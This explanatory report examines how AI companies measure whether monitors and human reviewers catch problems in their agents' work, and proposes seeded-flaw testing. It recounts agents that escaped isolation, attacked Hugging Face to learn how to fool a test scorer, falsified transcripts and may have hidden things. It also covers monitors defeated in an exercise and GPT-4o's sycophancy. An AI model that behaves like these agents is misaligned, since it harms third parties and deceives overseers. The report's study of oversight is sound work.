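The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of attacks, although the whole process catches only 27%. A monitor that flagged every attack would raise that to 34%, while a filter that discarded no real attacks would raise it to 54%. Without separate figures for each stage, neither the company's critics nor its managers can tell where improvement would help most.

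GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since easy attacks would inflate the results at every stage.

The fraction monitored matters because an unmonitored transcript cannot be flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says the company had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but the share not covered is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI also describes its monitoring as covering most deployment settings.

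The security-test incidents that Anthropic found in its past transcripts show how long a problem can go unnoticed. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's inference, and it can't be checked without knowing which runs the monitors covered at the time. But the delay is real evidence of how the whole process performed, which synthetic attacks on the monitor alone don't provide.

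### No published test of the human reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues found that nobody had published a test of the people who review the monitors' flags. They quote Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They also report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out small internal tests, but outsiders have no detection rate for reviewers at either company.

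The monitors have received much more attention. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test an automated reviewer at each company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and defeated its monitors with modest effort. METR judged that this would be very hard for the models of the time. Neither exercise measured what happens when a person has to decide whether to believe a correct flag.

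METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October 2026. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In their November report, Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's review but still conclude that nobody had run or published a test of the human reviewers.

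Overall risk can be low even if reviewers are inaccurate. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible, partly because the company believed its main model had no coherent dangerous goals. If that belief is correct, reviewers will rarely see sabotage, and their misses will do little harm. But a company would also have no confirmed cases if its reviewers dismissed real ones. It can distinguish these explanations only by testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

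### How seeded flaws would measure the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test in which a company plants flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity, then measures the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers missed. Similar tests already exist in other fields. Airport security officers face planted threats, and US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples whose correct results the staff don't know.

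Their measure gives one number for the whole process, which is useful to a government that wants to know whether problems get through. GovAI's stage-by-stage figures are more useful for working out which stage to fix. A company could publish both if it recorded, for each planted flaw, whether a monitor covered it, whether a filter discarded it and whether a person recognised it.

The human stage would require the most planted flaws to measure, because few would reach it. If reviewers caught 80% of the flaws they saw, they would need to see about 60 for the company to estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points. If the automated stages passed on 40% of planted flaws, the company would have to plant 150. It could instead place 60 directly in the reviewers' queue, but this would test only the reviewers. At five a week among Anthropic's 50 transcripts, placing all 60 would take twelve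 weeks.

Five planted flaws in 50 may already be too many. Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers who see a planted flaw every week could do better in the test than when real cases are months apart. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The measured detection rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit. If reviewers missed 40% of planted flaws, they would probably miss more than 40% of real ones of similar difficulty.

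The queue would also have to contain harmless transcripts that look suspicious. Without them, a reviewer could catch every planted flaw by escalating everything, and the company would learn nothing about the reviewer's judgement. The second filter exists to remove false positives, so the share of harmless flags that reviewers correctly dismiss matters as well as the share of real problems they escalate.

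Pistillo and colleagues want independent third parties or government assessors to examine what companies report. Apollo already does similar testing for both companies and could gain work from such a requirement. The case for outside checks is the same whoever does them, because a company that designs the flaws, grades its own staff and publishes the score can choose easy flaws without meaning to mislead anyone.

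### How long a person takes to respond

A correct flag helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. OpenAI reported all three times for a September 2026 incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

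Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment. A week may be soon enough to discover a pattern and change the next model, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is causing damage now. That requires systems that block actions as they happen.

Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000 and people could review only about 50 a week, they say, clearing the backlog could take years (100 weeks at exactly 50 a week), although they acknowledge that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. But the example assumes that people would have to read every flag. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, and its filter passes on about one in 2,000. At that rate, an extra 5,000 would add only two or three transcripts to the reviewers' queue. The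 surge might cause no backlog, and the danger would be that the filter had discarded nearly all of the new flags.

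## Three cases of quick human review

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of its human reviewers. But three episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how people worked when they had far more AI output than they could read, or had to decide whether to go ahead with a launch. In each case, they could have missed problems when choosing what to read, reading it or judging what it meant.

### Six days with 1,300 agent transcripts

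In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then spent six days over three visits to OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why.

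For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens. If the three investigators had worked twelve hours a day and only read, they would have had ten minutes per transcript. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and wrote part of their report during the visits.

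They therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model scanned the full set twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. It listed the most relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

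The investigators themselves read many of the messages, as well as passages from many transcripts, but they don't say how many. AI agents picked most of the passages, while others were random or came from OpenAI's researchers. For three of the twelve scans, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis, and they read the analysis from a fourth scan quickly. A scan could therefore have found something important that no person saw.

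The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer, and that they knew this was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a person. The scan for such attempts returned ten hits, of which between three and six were real examples of an agent considering alerting someone. With so few hits, false alarms took little time to check, but the investigators could not tell from the hits how many examples the scan had missed.

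Spot checks worked best where the investigators could get a definite answer from another source. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times with a program that AI agents had helped to write. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. But the investigators had no definite answer to check against when judging what a message meant or why an agent had acted. Single messages were hard to interpret without context, and the AI agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

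Wijk and colleagues caught some of the agents' errors late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors. They believe that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

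### How the investigators measured what they were missing

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much of the activity these covered, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the source of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, so the agent had missed half of the sources in the transcripts. From a larger sample, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

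A set with 30% of the activity is enough to reveal a common behaviour. But an important event that appeared in only one transcript would have about a 70% chance of being missing from the set. The investigators told OpenAI that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the main message board and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators repeated the check with 100 messages. They traced 99 to an agent in the set, and 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one message in 100 untraced, the upper bound on the share of activity not from these agents is just under 5%, so the sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". The investigators substantially expanded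 and revised their report after this visit.

The check worked because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done, so the transcripts could be checked against it. A team reviewing the flight-booking agent could do something similar with the airline's payment system, by picking 100 refunds at random and looking for the transcript in which the agent issued each one. If the team found only 30, it would know before anyone spent a week reading that most of the evidence was outside the transcripts it had.

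The check would still miss an agent that took part in the attack without using the message board, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board and the investigators tested them with messages from it. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the relevant communication.

Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that there were clearer examples of agents trying to hide from people, especially if there were only a few, or that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The researchers did not notice it lying, but they are not confident they would have.

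The terms of the investigation also limited it. OpenAI chose the dates covered, which ended before OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into the company's own systems. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Such a concern can cause a problem to be lost at the judgement stage, even after investigators have found and understood it.

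### A scan of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also kept these exchanges from being selected for any review, so reviewers had no chance to find problems in them for eleven months.

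When Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything the people had written and flag harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful answers) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
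| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Next Web does not say how long the reading took or whether anyone read a transcript twice. Reading 92 transcripts would take about two and a half hours at 96 seconds each, or about 41 hours at 27 minutes each, and either would be a small effort for a company that had just found an eleven-month gap in its safeguards.

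The 62 are the strongest part of the review. Staff read all of them, so they could not have missed a case in this group through unlucky sampling. The scan had also covered the whole period, so finding nothing in the 62 is some evidence about all the ordinary contractors' conversations, though how strong depends on how good the scan and the readers were.

Suppose there were k conversations in which an ordinary contractor really was seeking help with a weapon, and the scan and the reader together had a probability c of catching each one. If they caught or missed each conversation independently, the chance of finding none would be (1 − c)^k. With 95% confidence, finding none would then rule out:

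| Probability of catching each real case (c) | Number of real cases ruled out |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |

Even with a poor scan, these numbers are small relative to 133 million exchanges. But The Next Web gives no detection rate for either the scan or the readers, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. If every real case used wording the scan missed, c would be zero and the 62 would not rule anything out. The scan also covered only what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

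Reviewers may also misjudge what they read. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, and someone could spread a project over many short conversations. A reviewer who judged each transcript separately might see only harmless questions.

The review of the 30 red-teaming transcripts only checked whether people had used red-teaming as cover for misuse. This was plausible, because Anthropic says that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none involved misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still have involved it, at 95% confidence. Anthropic could have settled this by reading the other 348. It could also have checked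 the 757 transcripts from its own teams, unless it was willing to assume that no employee would misuse the models.

Reading the 30 flagged transcripts could show only whether the flags were false alarms, so it revealed almost nothing about the transcripts the scan never flagged. Reading 30 random unflagged transcripts would not have helped much either, because finding no problems in them would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of problems among unflagged transcripts. Finding none in 3,000 would lower that bound to 0.1%, which could still be a large number of conversations.

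A better test may not require reading any more transcripts. Anthropic presumably knows which red-teaming exercises dealt with biological weapons, so it could estimate the scan's detection rate by checking what fraction of the transcripts from those exercises the scan flagged. The estimate might be too high, since red-teamers have less reason than real attackers to disguise their questions, but it would show roughly which row of the table applies.

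Anthropic says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely, and it does not treat the clean result as proof that its safeguards are sound. It has also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the original report had not covered the contractors' platforms.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

The doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 came from in-house experts who had tried the model by hand, not from a review of a backlog of transcripts. Some of them reported that the model's tone and style had changed, but this warning was too vague for anyone to say what harm the change might cause, or to rule harm out. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the failure, does not say how many experts took part, how many conversations they had or how long they spent.

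The good results that outweighed the warning were weak evidence about sycophancy. None of the formal tests measured it, and the trial users' approval did not rule it out, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it believes weakened the influence that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval may therefore have both helped cause the sycophancy and helped the update pass its trial.

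The testers were the only check that picked up the problem before launch, but the team discounted their warning. Recording examples might have made it harder to dismiss. A note such as "praised a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, conversation 7" would have given the team something to test. OpenAI had already published guidelines telling its models to avoid sycophancy, so the problem didn't need a new category.

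Testers may also have doubts about good updates, so whether OpenAI should have listened is easier to judge afterwards than it was before the launch. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are seriously flawed, and that testers feel uneasy about nine of those and 27 of the other 90. Only a quarter of their warnings would be right. That would justify a few days of further tests, but not cancelling every update that felt wrong. OpenAI has not published figures like these. It could collect them by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what happened later.

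OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw from users, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so a common fault was almost certain to show up quickly after release.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the trial results were good. It said it would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

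A sycophancy test should catch the same fault next time without relying on anyone's intuition. Giving testers more influence could help catch faults that nobody has written a test for, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. The decision would still depend on someone's judgement under pressure to release the model.

### How the cases became known

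Outsiders learned about these cases because something went visibly wrong or a company chose to disclose it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and ChatGPT's users complained. The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered that its filters were off, but it reports that an outside tip revealed a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, and this access remained available for several weeks.

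Anthropic also did not find the security-test incidents until July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz uses this against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a model with serious and widespread faults. He asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse if it did not notice those incidents at the time.

Companies also decide which cases to describe. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and asked whether the draft left anything out. According to the model's critique, Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and could have published a less detailed account of it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway.

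Published cases therefore can't provide a detection rate. Suppose two companies each prepare ten flawed updates. Reviewers at the first company quietly stop six, and one of the four that go out causes a scandal. Reviewers at the second company stop none, and one of the ten causes a scandal. The first company's reviewers caught 60% of the flawed updates and the second company's caught none, but the public sees one failure at each. Publishing every reviewer's verdict, recorded before launch, would reveal the six updates that the first company stopped, but not the nine flawed updates at the second company that nobody has noticed.
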